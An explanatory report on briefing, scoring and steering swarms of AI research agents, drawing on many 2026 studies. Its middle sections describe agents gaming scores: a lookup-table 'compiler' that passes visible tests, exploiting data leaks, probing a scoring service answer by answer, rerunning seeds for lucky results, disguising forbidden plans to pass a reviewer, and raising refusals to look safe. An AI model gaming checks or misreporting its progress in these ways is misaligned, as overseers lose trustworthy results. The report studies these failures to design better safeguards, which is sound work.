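There is a strong case for defining the question precisely. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 agents the same data on trading in an exchange-traded fund and the same six hypotheses, one of which concerned the trend in trading volume from 2015 to 2024. Volume can mean the number of shares traded or their dollar value, which can grow when the price rises even if the number of shares doesn't. The choice between these two measures explained 95% of the variance in the agents' estimates of the trend. The middle half of all the estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points a year, but among agents that chose the same measure, it spanned at most 0.25.

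Neither definition is wrong. Having agents review one another's reports left the overall spread almost unchanged, but the disagreement at least showed that there was a choice to make. Gao and Xiao used two models with different tendencies, and much of the variation came from differences between the models. If a swarm ran on one model, its agents could all choose the same definition, and the person would receive a precise-looking estimate with no sign that another definition was possible.

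No brief can specify every choice the agents will have to make. The agents in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) had a fixed hypothesis and a fixed quantity to estimate, but they still chose different variables, regressions and ways to calculate the errors. So the brief should also ask the agents to list their choices and to try alternatives to any that might change the answer.

The wording of the question can also affect what agents conclude. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents assigned opposing beliefs reported different, often opposite, conclusions from the same data. An instruction such as "show that the new method causes the problem" comes close to assigning a belief, though few people would do that deliberately.

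Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, sort missing information into four kinds:

| Kind | Instruction | What the agent can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Write the summary" | For whom, and how long |
| Constraint | "List top customers" | Whether to rank by revenue or by number of orders |
| Input | "Use the latest dataset" | Which dataset, and where to find it |
| Context | "Deploy after tests" | Which tests |

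Pu and colleagues took tasks that models could already do and removed one or two pieces of information. On one set of tool-use tasks, the share that Claude Opus 4.5 completed in at least one of three attempts fell from 100% to 60.5% with one piece missing and to 38.7% with two. They deliberately included many omissions that made agents fail, so everyday omissions probably lower completion rates less. Vague wording can be worse than leaving something out. A phrase like "the file" often led agents to a confident wrong guess, whereas they sometimes noticed when information was missing entirely and asked for it.

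In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected the questions that three junior researchers put to a literature-search agent over two weeks, and compared the first version of each with the last. In 176 cases, the researcher had added something. The first version lacked the scope, such as a period or population, in 45% of these cases, a precise technical term in 37%, and preferences about the answer in 33%. When the team removed such details from benchmark questions, the agents' answers met the original need less well, but the citations supported the claims about as well as before. Checking the references would therefore not reveal that an answer addressed a different question.

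The same thing happens with experiments. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, describe a plan that named both accuracy and recall (the share of true cases that a system finds) without giving either priority. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, asked about this only after they added a review step, and the user chose accuracy. Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas*, imagine an overnight run in which an agent narrows six model families to two and adopts a scoring threshold that discards partly correct answers. Both choices may be reasonable, but a person needs to know about them before drawing any general conclusion.

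### Questions before and during the run

Agents can make up for an incomplete brief by asking questions. In *Ambig-SWE* (2025), a benchmark of coding tasks with missing details, agents that could question the user performed up to 74% better than agents that couldn't. But how much an answer helps depends on when the agent gets it.

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, withheld information from agents and supplied it at set points. When the goal was left unclear, agents completed 40% of one set of tasks in at least one of three attempts. They completed 78% if the missing information came a tenth of the way through, nearly as many as with full instructions. This fell to 50% if it came 30% of the way through, and by 70% the information no longer helped. Supplying missing inputs, such as which data to use, helped until about halfway. These tasks took only six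 to 20 actions and some of the comparisons rest on few cases, so the percentages won't carry over to a run of several days. The explanation for the difference is that a wrong goal affects all the work that follows, whereas agents can often find a missing file themselves, and this probably holds for longer runs too.

When agents decided for themselves whether to ask clarifying questions, they asked too late or never. Gulati and colleagues ran 100 sessions with each of three models. GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models may well be better at this, but it's safer not to depend on it. Before the full launch, the agents can list everything they find ambiguous and what they would otherwise assume, and the person can correct the list in a few minutes.

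Petridis and colleagues also propose rough drafts to help people discover what they want, and quick test runs to expose hidden constraints. For research, the draft can be a report with headings and labelled charts but no data. The person can then check whether the charts would help with the decision before spending the budget.

Once a run is under way, a question may stop the work until somebody answers it. So the brief should separate the choices agents may make and record from the few they must bring to a person. It should also be a file that agents reread. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents lost effective use of their instructions when the harness compressed their working memory. One neuroscientist whom Suh and colleagues interviewed keeps research objectives and preferences in a file called mission.md and has the agent consult it at every review.

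### A one-line goal, rewritten

Suppose a researcher's entire brief to a swarm of AI agents is "Find out why the new training method makes the model worse at admitting ignorance." The swarm could follow that instruction and still produce something useless in at least three ways.

- The agents count every "I think" as an admission of ignorance and report that the problem doesn't exist.
- They name a plausible cause, such as too few "I don't know" examples in the training data, but never remove it to see whether the problem goes away.
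- They skip the explanation and train the model to say "I don't know" more often, including to questions it can answer.

Any of these reports could be well written, with accurate numbers. A better brief might read:

> **Question and purpose:** Why does the new method make the model admit ignorance less often than the old one does? We will use the answer on Wednesday to decide whether to change the training data or drop the method.
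>
> **Definition:** Use only questions that both models get wrong in at least eight of ten tries. A reply admits ignorance if it states that the model doesn't know and gives no answer.
>
> **What counts as an answer:** An answer is a cause whose removal restores at least half of the lost admissions. This must hold on questions you didn't use to find the cause and in three separate training runs, without more refusals on questions the model can answer. "We found no such cause" is also an answer.
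>
> **Fixed:** Use both model sizes and all the question sets supplied. Don't change the definition or the scoring code. Don't work on a fix.
>
> **Budget:** You have 1,000 GPU-hours to use by Tuesday at 9 a.m. Keep 200 for repeating the main result.
>
> **Starting directions:** Assign one agent each to the training data, the reward, the length of answers, and the possibility that our measurement is wrong. A fifth agent should look wherever the others aren't looking. Leave your direction if the evidence points elsewhere.
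>
> **Stop or ask:** Reproduce the drop first. If you can't within 50 GPU-hours, stop and report. Ask before leaving out a model size or question set. Make other choices yourselves and record them.
>
> **Report:** Write two pages, starting with the answer and the best evidence against it. List the causes you ruled out, the choices this brief left open and whether they affect the result, and any required work you didn't do. Link every number to the script that produced it.

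The definition stops the agents from counting hedges, the removal test stops them from guessing at a cause, and the ban on fixes keeps them focused on the question. The brief prescribes only one early step, reproducing the drop, because all the later work depends on it.

If two causes each account for a third of the drop, neither meets the brief's threshold of half, and agents that follow the brief exactly will still report that they found nothing. Asking for partial causes as well would fix that. The harder problem is that the threshold gives the five agents a target, and before Tuesday's deadline they may keep trying different analyses until one appears to explain half of the lost admissions.

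## Setting a score that agents cannot easily game

That threshold would probably do little harm if one researcher tested three possible causes by hand, but five agents might test a hundred in a few days. If the measurement is noisy, one of the hundred may pass by luck. If the measurement has a flaw, one of the hundred is also much more likely to pass because of it than one of three. Luck is easier to deal with, because anyone can calculate roughly how much of it to expect.

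### How much of a winning score is luck

Suppose a model trained with the old method admits ignorance on 40% of the questions it can't answer, and a model trained with the new method does so on 20%. To count as the cause, something has to restore 10 of the lost 20 points when the agents remove it. Now suppose the agents try 20 removals and none has any effect. Every retrained model still has a true rate of 20%, but on a test of 50 questions the measured rate varies by chance, with a standard deviation of

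√(0.2 × 0.8 / 50) ≈ 0.057

or 5.7 percentage points. Chance errors like these roughly follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives a formula from which one can work out the expected highest of *n* draws. In standard deviations, it is

E(n) = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(n−1) dx

where φ(x) is the height of the curve at *x* and Φ(x) is the chance that a single draw falls below *x*. For 20 draws this comes to 1.87. On average, then, the best of 20 useless removals will appear to restore about 10.6 points, and the agents will report a cause that doesn't exist.

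| Equally good attempts | Winner's expected luck, in standard deviations | On 50 questions | On 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 4.8 points | 2.4 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 10.6 points | 5.3 points |
| 150 | 2.65 | 15.0 points | 7.5 points |

When agents make 150 attempts instead of 20, luck adds less than 50% more to the best score, while using four times as many test questions halves the amount luck adds. A bigger test therefore usually protects against luck better than a limit on attempts.

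*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that, in general, someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if each estimate is unbiased. The calculation above probably somewhat overstates the usual disappointment. It assumes that the attempts' errors are independent, but attempts scored on the same questions share some of their error. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the 10.6 points fall to 7.5. The calculation also assumes that no attempt is really better than another. If true quality varies as much as the noise does, about half of the winner's lead over the average attempt is real.

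The attempt with the highest score is still the best one to pick, but its score is unreliable because luck helped it win. Testing it again on new questions gives a fair estimate, because that luck doesn't carry over.

A result that scores well by luck does more damage in a team, because the other agents build on it. Gao and colleagues tried to prevent this in a team of agents that had no central planner. Their system estimates how much the score varies when the same code runs with different random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in training. An improvement of more than two standard deviations immediately becomes the team's new starting point, while a smaller one has to succeed again with a second seed.

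The rule takes little compute, but two standard deviations is a weak threshold when agents test many changes. Even if the team knows the true score of its starting point, there is about a 90% chance that at least one of 100 useless changes will pass by luck. Repeating every apparent winner, whatever its margin, would be safer and would usually take only a few more runs.

### Flaws that a search will find

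More questions don't help if the score has a flaw, because an attempt that exploits the flaw scores well every time. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) studied this in *SpecBench* with 30 programming tasks. They gave agents a written specification and visible tests that each checked one feature. Hidden tests combined the same features without adding any requirement. In a database task, for example, the visible tests checked joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test required both in one query.

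The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often did much worse on the hidden ones. The 90th-percentile gap between visible and hidden test scores grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size.

In one run, an agent had to write a C compiler. It produced a real one, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later, the agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a table, and wrote a "compiler" that looked up the answers. This passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept whatever scored highest, so it kept the table instead of the real compiler. Stopping the search earlier could have produced a better program.

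Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which seems too broad because deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agents wrote features that worked alone but not together, which is closer to incompetence. Either way, the person relying on the score gets a program that passes its tests but doesn't work. Longer searches didn't reliably close the gap. Adding visible tests for combinations of features cut it from 35 points to 9 on the database task but widened it by 25 points on the C compiler.

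The flaw can also be in the data. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) planted shortcuts in three prediction tasks. In one, each row of a table belonged to an entity, such as a user, and the same entities appeared in the training data and the public test. An agent could raise its public score by looking up an entity's earlier values instead of learning what predicts them, but this was useless on a hidden test with new entities.

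Across seven agents, AI judges classed 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. Telling the agents not to exploit such leaks lowered the rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%, and most of that drop came from one model. Asking the agents to assess the validity of each experiment as they logged it made no difference. Six of the seven agents showed in most of their hacked runs that they had recognised the problem.

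These agents are older than today's best. In half of the runs, the agents weren't told that the predictions must work for new users, so using the shortcut arguably met the request. But the agents that were warned behaved much the same, so a line in the research brief is weak protection. Changing the harness may help more. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), an automatic search repeatedly rewrote an agent's harness, and the rate of reward hacking on a set of programming tasks fell from 55% to 32%. The experiment doesn't show which changes were responsible.

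### What the nine agents found

Wen and colleagues worked hard to make the score in their nine-agent study difficult to game. They withheld the correct answers and removed patterns in the data that might reveal them. In addition to the chat task, they prepared two tasks in which models had to judge whether solutions to mathematics and coding problems were correct. The agents still found several ways to cheat.

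Some of these used shortcuts in the data. In mathematics, the agents noticed that the most common answer to a problem is often the right one. In coding, they worked out which solutions came from the same language model, and which of these groups contained more correct solutions. They also wrote tests and ran the solutions against them. That would help someone who only wanted to know which programs worked, but Wen and colleagues wanted to know how well a strong model can learn from a weak teacher, and running the code involves neither model. Whether something is a hack depends on what the person wanted to learn, which is another reason to state the purpose in the brief.

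Other hacks exploited the scoring service, which accepted unlimited submissions. In an extreme case, an agent trained a model with many random seeds, kept the luckiest result and used it to train the next generation of models. Agents also worked out correct answers by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose or fell. They did this for the five examples they were least sure of.

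None of the researchers had predicted any of these hacks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work, which would leave agents with almost no feedback. Under any practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and cheated in the same ways. Rounding the score might hide the effect of a single answer, but an agent could get around that by changing several answers at once.

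The agents could query the test as often as they liked, so their score of 0.97 is probably too high, by an unknown amount. Wen and colleagues therefore tried two methods from the chat task on mathematics and coding, allowing only the settings to change. The best method worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on coding, because it relied heavily on the strong model's untrained guesses, which are much worse for code.

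Wen and colleagues also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The best configuration gained 0.5 points on a held-out test, which was within the noise. They suspect their own setup was at fault, because it asked the model only for a one-word choice between two replies, without any reasoning. The trial is therefore weak evidence against the method, but anyone who had seen only the 0.97 would have expected a much larger gain.

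An ordinary held-out test would have missed some of the hacks. On mathematics and coding, the methods that relied on shortcuts also did well on test questions that were harder or came from another source. The most common answer to a mathematics problem, for instance, is probably a good guess in most collections of problems.

### A tighter design

Chen and colleagues published their study of ten alignment failures in August 2026, four months after the nine-agent study, and their design closes several of these gaps. Their agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, submitted a trained model instead of a list of predictions, so they couldn't adjust answers one at a time. A separate evaluator tested the model and returned only overall results, and the operating system kept the agents from reading the held-out data. Before any training, another copy of Opus 4.8 read the code and rejected methods that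 used benchmark data, text written by the agent itself, or data from any larger model. Agents that edited approved code had to get it approved again.

The agents also had to improve on several benchmarks at once, and the results of a team that had only one show why this matters. The team's best method closed 71% of the gap to perfect performance on its benchmark for prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing. On two other benchmarks, the method closed 2% of the gap on one and widened the gap by 12% on the other.

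With several benchmarks, the best methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs) to 96% for reward hacking. The agents were optimising for these benchmarks, so the independent tests are more informative. In one of these tests, a behavioural audit, a model generates a new situation meant to provoke the failure and talks with the trained model for up to five turns. A judge model then rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The agents' methods did better than no training for almost every failure and conversation length. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, though the largest had only 14 billion parameters.

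The audits also suggest that much of the last stretch of the climb was worth little. For two failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different places in the ranking:

| Failure | Untrained model | Method near the middle | Winning method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 7.5 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Prompt injection | 8.7 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

Lower ratings are safer, so the middling method did nearly as well as the winner on prompt injection and at least as well on deception. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods per failure, too few to establish a pattern. But these results are roughly what we would expect if the highest scores depended a good deal on luck or quirks of the benchmarks.

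The comparison with people needs the same caution. Twenty-eight researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety wrote 30 ideas for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers never saw a score and couldn't revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 methods. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat this as a direct comparison. The result is good evidence that running many trials helps, but much weaker evidence that agents have better ideas.

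The design was weakest at catching harm that the score didn't measure. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but their tests were too small to detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. The winning models all passed, even though they got worse at following instructions on all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them.

A stricter check made more difference in a week-long run on a larger model, where agents worked on ten safety problems together. Chen and colleagues had added a check for excessive refusals in advance, because refusing more is the easiest way to look safe. Of the 73 submissions they rejected, 69 failed this check. The highest-scoring submission reached 48 points but refused harmless requests more often. The best submission that passed every check reached 22.

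They also had a monitor search the agents' records for cheating, and confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%). In 26 of these cases, the agent had rerun the same model hoping to get a higher score by chance. Other agents imitated a benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. Only one of the 39 methods ranked in the top three for its failure, and none became a reported result.

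This is far below the rate that Prasad and colleagues found. The tasks and definitions differ, but it's plausible that the stricter environment left fewer cheats worth trying. The true rate may be higher than 2.4%, because the monitor could count only the cheats it detected. Chen and colleagues say that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid the monitor.

In a further trial, agents running Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an early version of Opus 4.8. They closed 65% of the safety gap within about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released model. The agents were optimising the audit score, so the 65% needs to be confirmed with a different test. Nobody has tested whether any of the study's gains survive further training.

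### Steps for setting the score

For the run on admitting ignorance, a person could proceed as follows.

1. **Write down what counts as success before the launch.** The brief already sets a threshold. The person should add that the cause must pass on questions the agents have never seen, and decide what to do with a near miss. After a long run, it's tempting to decide that eight points is close enough.

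2. **Use several scores, and measure what the agents might sacrifice.** Three question sets from different sources are better than one large set with a single set of quirks. A method should have to do well on all of them, so that a big gain on one can't hide a failure on another. The share of answerable questions that the model still answers belongs in the score as well, with enough questions to detect a drop that would matter.

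3. **Measure the noise and try to cheat.** Running the unchanged model several times shows how much the score varies. With 100 useless attempts and 800 questions, the winner's expected luck is about 3.5 points, comfortably below a threshold of 10. An agent can also spend a few hours before the launch trying to game the score. Since Wen and colleagues predicted none of their agents' hacks, this may well find flaws that people would miss.

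4. **Keep the scoring and the logs outside the agents' reach.** In *AIRA_2* (2026), a system of research agents, the agents never report their own results. Separate software calculates every score, and the agents see the number but not the correct answers. Wen and colleagues also stored shared findings and code outside the sandboxes so that agents couldn't delete them by accident. The log should include every submission, because nobody can estimate the winner's luck without knowing how many attempts there were.

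5. **Divide the held-out data by purpose.** *AIRA_2* uses one set of data to guide the search, another to choose the final method, and a third to test it. The third set should stay closed until the choice is final, and the person should use it only once. If the method fails and the agents return to work knowing the result, the next attempt needs a new test.

6. **Make the last test different in the right way.** Chen and colleagues wanted held-out benchmarks to involve the same kind of failure in new material. Lying under pressure and following an instruction to lie are both deception, for instance, but a cure for one needn't cure the other. For admitting ignorance, the last test could use questions on another subject by different writers. If possible, the person should also try the result on another model.

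The last test can use outside models instead of a dataset. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, had an agent build benchmarks that other models would find difficult. The easiest way to succeed was to write impossible tasks, or tasks that happened to defeat the particular models used for scoring. Li and colleagues therefore had AI judges check whether the tasks were valid and feasible. They also had outside models attempt the tasks, and never showed the agent the results. If a benchmark is hard only for the models used for scoring, the outside models will do much better on it.

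On Tuesday, the agents might report a cause whose removal restored 14 points on their own questions. If removing it restores only three points on the new questions, the person should record that the run found no cause that met the rule, however convincing the explanation sounds.

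## Steering a run while it is under way

A person who doesn't check the run until Tuesday won't know before then whether the agents spent the weekend on the wrong thing. The agents may have settled on one cause on Friday night and used the rest of the budget on variations of it. Someone who checked on Saturday could have assigned two of them to something else. But checking takes time, and a person who intervenes too readily can stop work on a good idea before the agents have tested it properly.

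### When to look in

People can check a run at fixed times, when the work could go in more than one direction, when an alarm goes off, or not at all.

| When | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| At fixed times, such as every morning | Attention, even when nothing has happened | A mistake just after one visit, which other agents build on until the next |
| At branch points | Idle agents, if they have to wait for an answer | Slow drift, where no single step looks like a choice |
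| When an alarm fires | Work to set the alarms, and interruptions from false ones | Any failure that nobody thought of in advance |
| Not at all | Nothing until the end | Everything until the budget is gone |

*DiscoveryAgent* (2026) returns control to the scientist after each round of research, with a report and several candidate directions based on the evidence so far. The scientist picks one and can add guidance, such as a ban on causal language. This lets the scientist step in when the aim of the work changes, without having to supervise individual tool calls.

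Somebody or something has to recognise a branch point, though. In *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026), an agent decides after each cycle whether to pause for a person. It should pause if the person's intent is ambiguous, the possible next steps are incompatible, or more work would add little. Those are sensible criteria, but an agent that has misread the question may see no ambiguity in it. In Gulati and colleagues' tests, agents that could ask questions mostly asked too late or never, so it's safer to set at least a few checkpoints beforehand.

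Some work should run without interruption. *PACE-SIMS* (2026), a system that runs a mass spectrometer, treats the placement of checkpoints as part of the experimental plan and checks some series of measurements only as a whole. A comparison of two training methods should also run uninterrupted, because if a person changes the settings halfway through, the two halves may no longer be comparable.

### Ten weeks with one agent

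*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, an August 2026 study by Aon Safdar and Mohamed Saadeldin, gives the fullest record of steering. They had one agent work for about ten weeks on improving the design of a vision transformer, a type of neural network that classifies pictures. Ordinary vision transformers use an operation called attention to compare different parts of a picture. This one could use attention only to compare channels, the features that the network computes across the whole picture, so the usual published recipes didn't fit.

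The agent ran one experiment at a time. It proposed a single change, wrote down its reasons, submitted the job and stopped until the result came in. It kept the change if it beat the best design so far and undid it otherwise. It tested about 100 hypotheses this way, in roughly 150 jobs that used 2,400 GPU-hours.

Safdar and Saadeldin list nine human interventions:

| When | What people did |
|---|---|
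| Start | Issued the research brief |
| First stage (small pictures in ten classes) | Told the agent to end its turn after submitting a job, instead of repeatedly checking the queue |
| After 42 hypotheses | Gave it access to the research literature, made it cite a source or admit that it had none, and allowed changes to the code |
| Start of the second stage (100 classes) | Allowed a larger model and told the agent to retune the training settings |
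| During the second stage | Pointed out a plateau and asked for structural changes before new settings |
| During the second stage | Made the agent read its whole log at the start of each session, and introduced a summary of it |
| End of the second stage | Required bold structural ideas and a check of each one's novelty, and listed five possible directions |
| Start of the third stage | Switched to ImageNet, a much larger and harder collection of pictures |
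| After 18 hypotheses there | Stopped the run |

Safdar and Saadeldin call all of these interventions strategic because the agent still chose every experiment. That description is mostly fair, but the list of five directions came close to choosing for the agent. It had passed over several other directions named in its brief, yet it tried versions of all five on the list. The nine interventions also leave out much of the human work. During active periods, someone spent one to two hours a day watching for failures and unblocking the agent.

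In the first stage, the agent's first hypothesis was to add a feedforward layer to each attention block. This raised accuracy from 69.67% to 91.08%, which was 79.5% of all the improvement on the ten-class pictures. But feedforward layers are standard in transformers, and the log lists the change as a configuration setting, so the jump probably reflects a weak starting design more than any great insight.

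Twelve more hypotheses brought accuracy to 94.11%. During the plateau that followed, the agent tested 29 hypotheses, nearly all of them new settings for the same design. Six succeeded, and together they added about one point.

The plateau ended with the third intervention in the table. Only two of the first 42 hypotheses had changed the model's code, compared with 16 of the next 21. Those 21 raised accuracy to 96.59%, with about twice as much improvement per experiment as during the plateau. The gain can't be credited to the literature alone, because people also allowed code changes and asked for new mechanisms at the same time, and nobody tested the three separately.

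Safdar and Saadeldin mainly blame the keep-or-discard rule for the agent spending 29 experiments adjusting settings. A small adjustment to a working design has a fair chance of an immediate gain. A new mechanism may do worse at first, because all the other settings suit the old one, and the agent then has to discard it before tuning it. The rule also keeps only one design at a time, so the agent couldn't develop two rivals side by side, go back to an earlier design, or combine two ideas that had each failed alone.

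The rule was too lenient in another way. The agent kept one change that gained 0.01 points, which is one picture in the standard test set of 10,000. Later experiments therefore had to beat a score that was probably partly luck.

Part of the timidity seems to come from the model itself. After a bold idea failed, the agent went back to small changes for several rounds, even though its instructions allowed another bold attempt. Near the end of the run it found a modest improvement, then tried five variations on it, all of which failed. While doing so, it repeatedly wrote that it should move to a different family of methods, but then proposed another variation. A person who read only its stated plans would have thought it was already correcting the problem.

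The agent also kept relying on old conclusions when conditions changed. Three training choices had opposite effects on the ten-class and 100-class image datasets, but the agent retested them only after people told it to retune. A change of scale or dataset is therefore a good time for people to check the run, even if it seems to be going well.

This evidence comes from a single run of one agent on one problem, with no human researcher working on the same problem for comparison. Another run might have gone differently. The study also cannot show how much of the plateau came from the agent making only cautious changes and how much from a lack of remaining improvements, since a model that is already 95% accurate has little room to improve. The run is good evidence that an agent can stay with one design for weeks, but weak evidence of how much a timely nudge would help.

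### Moving 10,000 agents

The agents that OpenAI ran on the Navier–Stokes problem sent 2.7 million messages in 88 hours, an average of more than eight a second, so nobody could have read them all as they were sent. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), people steered the run by deciding what whole groups of agents should work on.

The effort began on 1 September with all the open Millennium Prize problems and a few others. The official Navier–Stokes problem has four versions. In two, the goal is to prove that the flow always stays smooth, and in the other two, that it can break down. People gave the opposing versions to separate groups of agents, so the effort didn't depend on guessing the right answer at the start. Agents could communicate within their group.

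People also set some easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and, to the researchers' surprise, proved that the flow can break down with no outside force. The researchers then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. They took agents off the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler result to work from. When a version of the model with further training became available, they switched the agents to it.

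Throughout the run, the researchers encouraged groups of agents to try different approaches. They later used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and put them into new prompts. The group of about 10,000 agents that found the solution had received such prompts. Its proof passed a formal check, though credit for it is still disputed. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

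OpenAI doesn't describe a comparison group that worked without the merged insights, and the model improved partway through, so nobody can tell which decisions mattered. Merging insights later still makes sense, because it gives groups time to gather some evidence on each idea. If groups share everything from the start, they may all follow whichever idea looks best at first. The decision to move agents to Navier–Stokes rested on a proof that mathematicians could check, which is a much better reason to change course than most research provides.

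### Holding agents to a direction

Du and Chung (2026) studied what to do when no such signal exists in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* They argue that without a score, agents give up on hard questions too soon, move to easier ones and then justify those as important. This is almost the reverse of the problem in the ten-week study.

Station is a shared environment in which six agents running on three companies' models choose their own directions, run experiments and publish papers for one another. A run lasts 300 ticks with no human involvement, and a tick passes when every agent has taken one turn. One agent becomes the Supervisor. Every other established agent must submit a proposal to the Supervisor and commit to the direction it proposes for at least 60 ticks.

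The Supervisor meets regularly with the agents. When an agent asks to switch ideas early, the Supervisor almost always refuses and tells it to debug or try another version of the same idea. The Supervisor's instructions forbid it to suggest research directions. A second mechanism, Meta Reflection, stops each agent every 50 ticks for a written review of its work by GPT-5.5, which plays the role of an outside expert.

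Du and Chung gave Station the research questions from three published papers and withheld the findings. On average, its reports recovered 62.7% of those findings, while two other research systems recovered between 14% and 21%. When they removed the Supervisor and the reviews for one of the questions, recovery fell from 75.8% to 57.9%, and the average project length fell from 67 ticks to 55.5. The unsupervised agents kept describing the network they were studying and were less likely to use what they had found to change its behaviour.

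That result is encouraging, but Du and Chung removed the Supervisor and the reviews together, so the Supervisor may account for only part of the effect. The reviews also influence direction, because some of their prompts include requests for new ideas or a 60-tick plan. Station as a whole therefore involves more steering than the Supervisor alone provides.

Agents that have to stick to their choices also have to stick to bad ones. An author of one of the original papers rated 24 agent proposals that didn't overlap with the paper's findings, and gave 75% of them one or two points out of five. Station had recovered 61.2% of the findings by tick 100, and the next 200 ticks added only 1.5 percentage points. The agents may have found other things in those ticks that this test doesn't count, but a person who checked the run at tick 100 might well have asked for something different.

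OpenAI's researchers moved agents partway through a run, and Station's Supervisor refuses to, but the two policies are more compatible than they seem. A proof about a closely related problem is strong evidence that a direction is promising, while a few failed experiments are weak evidence that it isn't, especially if the code may have bugs. So a person can reasonably move agents at any time because of a result that somebody can check, but make them wait if the only reason to move is a few failures.

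### Why supervisors lose track

A person can follow a sensible policy only if they still understand what the agents are doing. People have supervised automatic systems in cockpits and control rooms for decades, and they often lose track of what those systems are doing.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that automation leaves the operator to watch for failures and take over when one occurs, while making both harder. Even a motivated person can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. To take over, the operator has to understand the current state of the process, which takes time. Some plant operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

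In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris gave people a navigation task with an expert system that later failed. People who had handed over more of the decisions understood the situation less well and were slower to decide once the system failed. Endsley and Kiris attribute this mainly to people passively receiving information instead of actively working it out.

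In their review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found that people become complacent about automation when other tasks compete for their attention. This happens to experts as well as novices, and practice alone doesn't prevent it.

A researcher who does other work while a swarm runs in the background fits that description closely. But a researcher usually has hours to respond, while a pilot may have seconds, so a slow reaction matters less. The loss of understanding probably matters more, because a research update takes much more interpretation than a warning light. Checking the run a few times with a specific question in mind is likely to work better than keeping a dashboard open all day. Writing down a guess before reading each update may also help, since it makes the researcher reason about the run first.

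Adjusting how often a system pauses for review to match a person's past decisions can make complacency worse. *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a mechanism that pauses a research system when its estimated uncertainty is high. It pauses more often at stages where the person tends to overrule the system and less often where the person tends to approve. This saves time if the approvals are careful, but if the person has been approving without reading, the system will gradually stop pausing for review.

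### What tests with research agents have found

Liu and colleagues also compared seven schedules of human input on ten machine-learning topics. Their system works through 23 stages, from scoping the question to checking the citations, and produces a paper that gets a quality score from 1 to 10.

| Where people stepped in | Valid papers, of 10 | Mean quality | Papers scoring 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
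| Nowhere | 8 | 4.03 | 2 |
| Three fixed gates | 10 | 5.03 | 5 |
| Three points before the experiments | 8 | 4.28 | 3 |
| Three points after the experiments | 6 | 5.08 | 3 |
| Six chosen points, before and after | 8 | 7.27 | 7 |
| Every phase boundary | 7 | 4.86 | 3 |
| Every stage | 10 | 5.19 | 5 |

Early and late guidance fixed different problems. On one topic, early guidance cut an unworkable design of 240 experimental conditions to 60. Late guidance kept the conclusions in line with the measurements, but it couldn't make up for missing experimental evidence.

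In another case, a system running alone compared eight ways of testing a model and got exactly the same result for all eight. Its number checker passed the paper because the system had measured the zeros it reported. The agents' instructions called for a pilot run that warns of identical results, but the paper still went through. With human input at the six points, the system had to check that the methods gave different outcomes, and it produced a usable comparison.

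Stepping in at six well-chosen stages does look better than not stepping in at all. It's harder to believe that it also beats stepping in at every stage. Liu and colleagues gave every schedule the same input at the stages it covered, so the schedule that covered every stage included the input from those six. They attribute its lower quality to noise from approvals at unimportant stages. But it's hard to see why mere approvals would lower quality by two points, and with ten topics some of the gap could be luck. The test also can't show what happens when a person gets tired, because the input was the same in every schedule.

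*Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes how a small team steered agents for 34 days through a competition to predict how human cells respond when scientists suppress particular genes. The official grader accepted only two entries a day, so the agents relied on a substitute score of their own. The team's official score rose from 0.104 to 0.234, which put it 123rd of 1,458.

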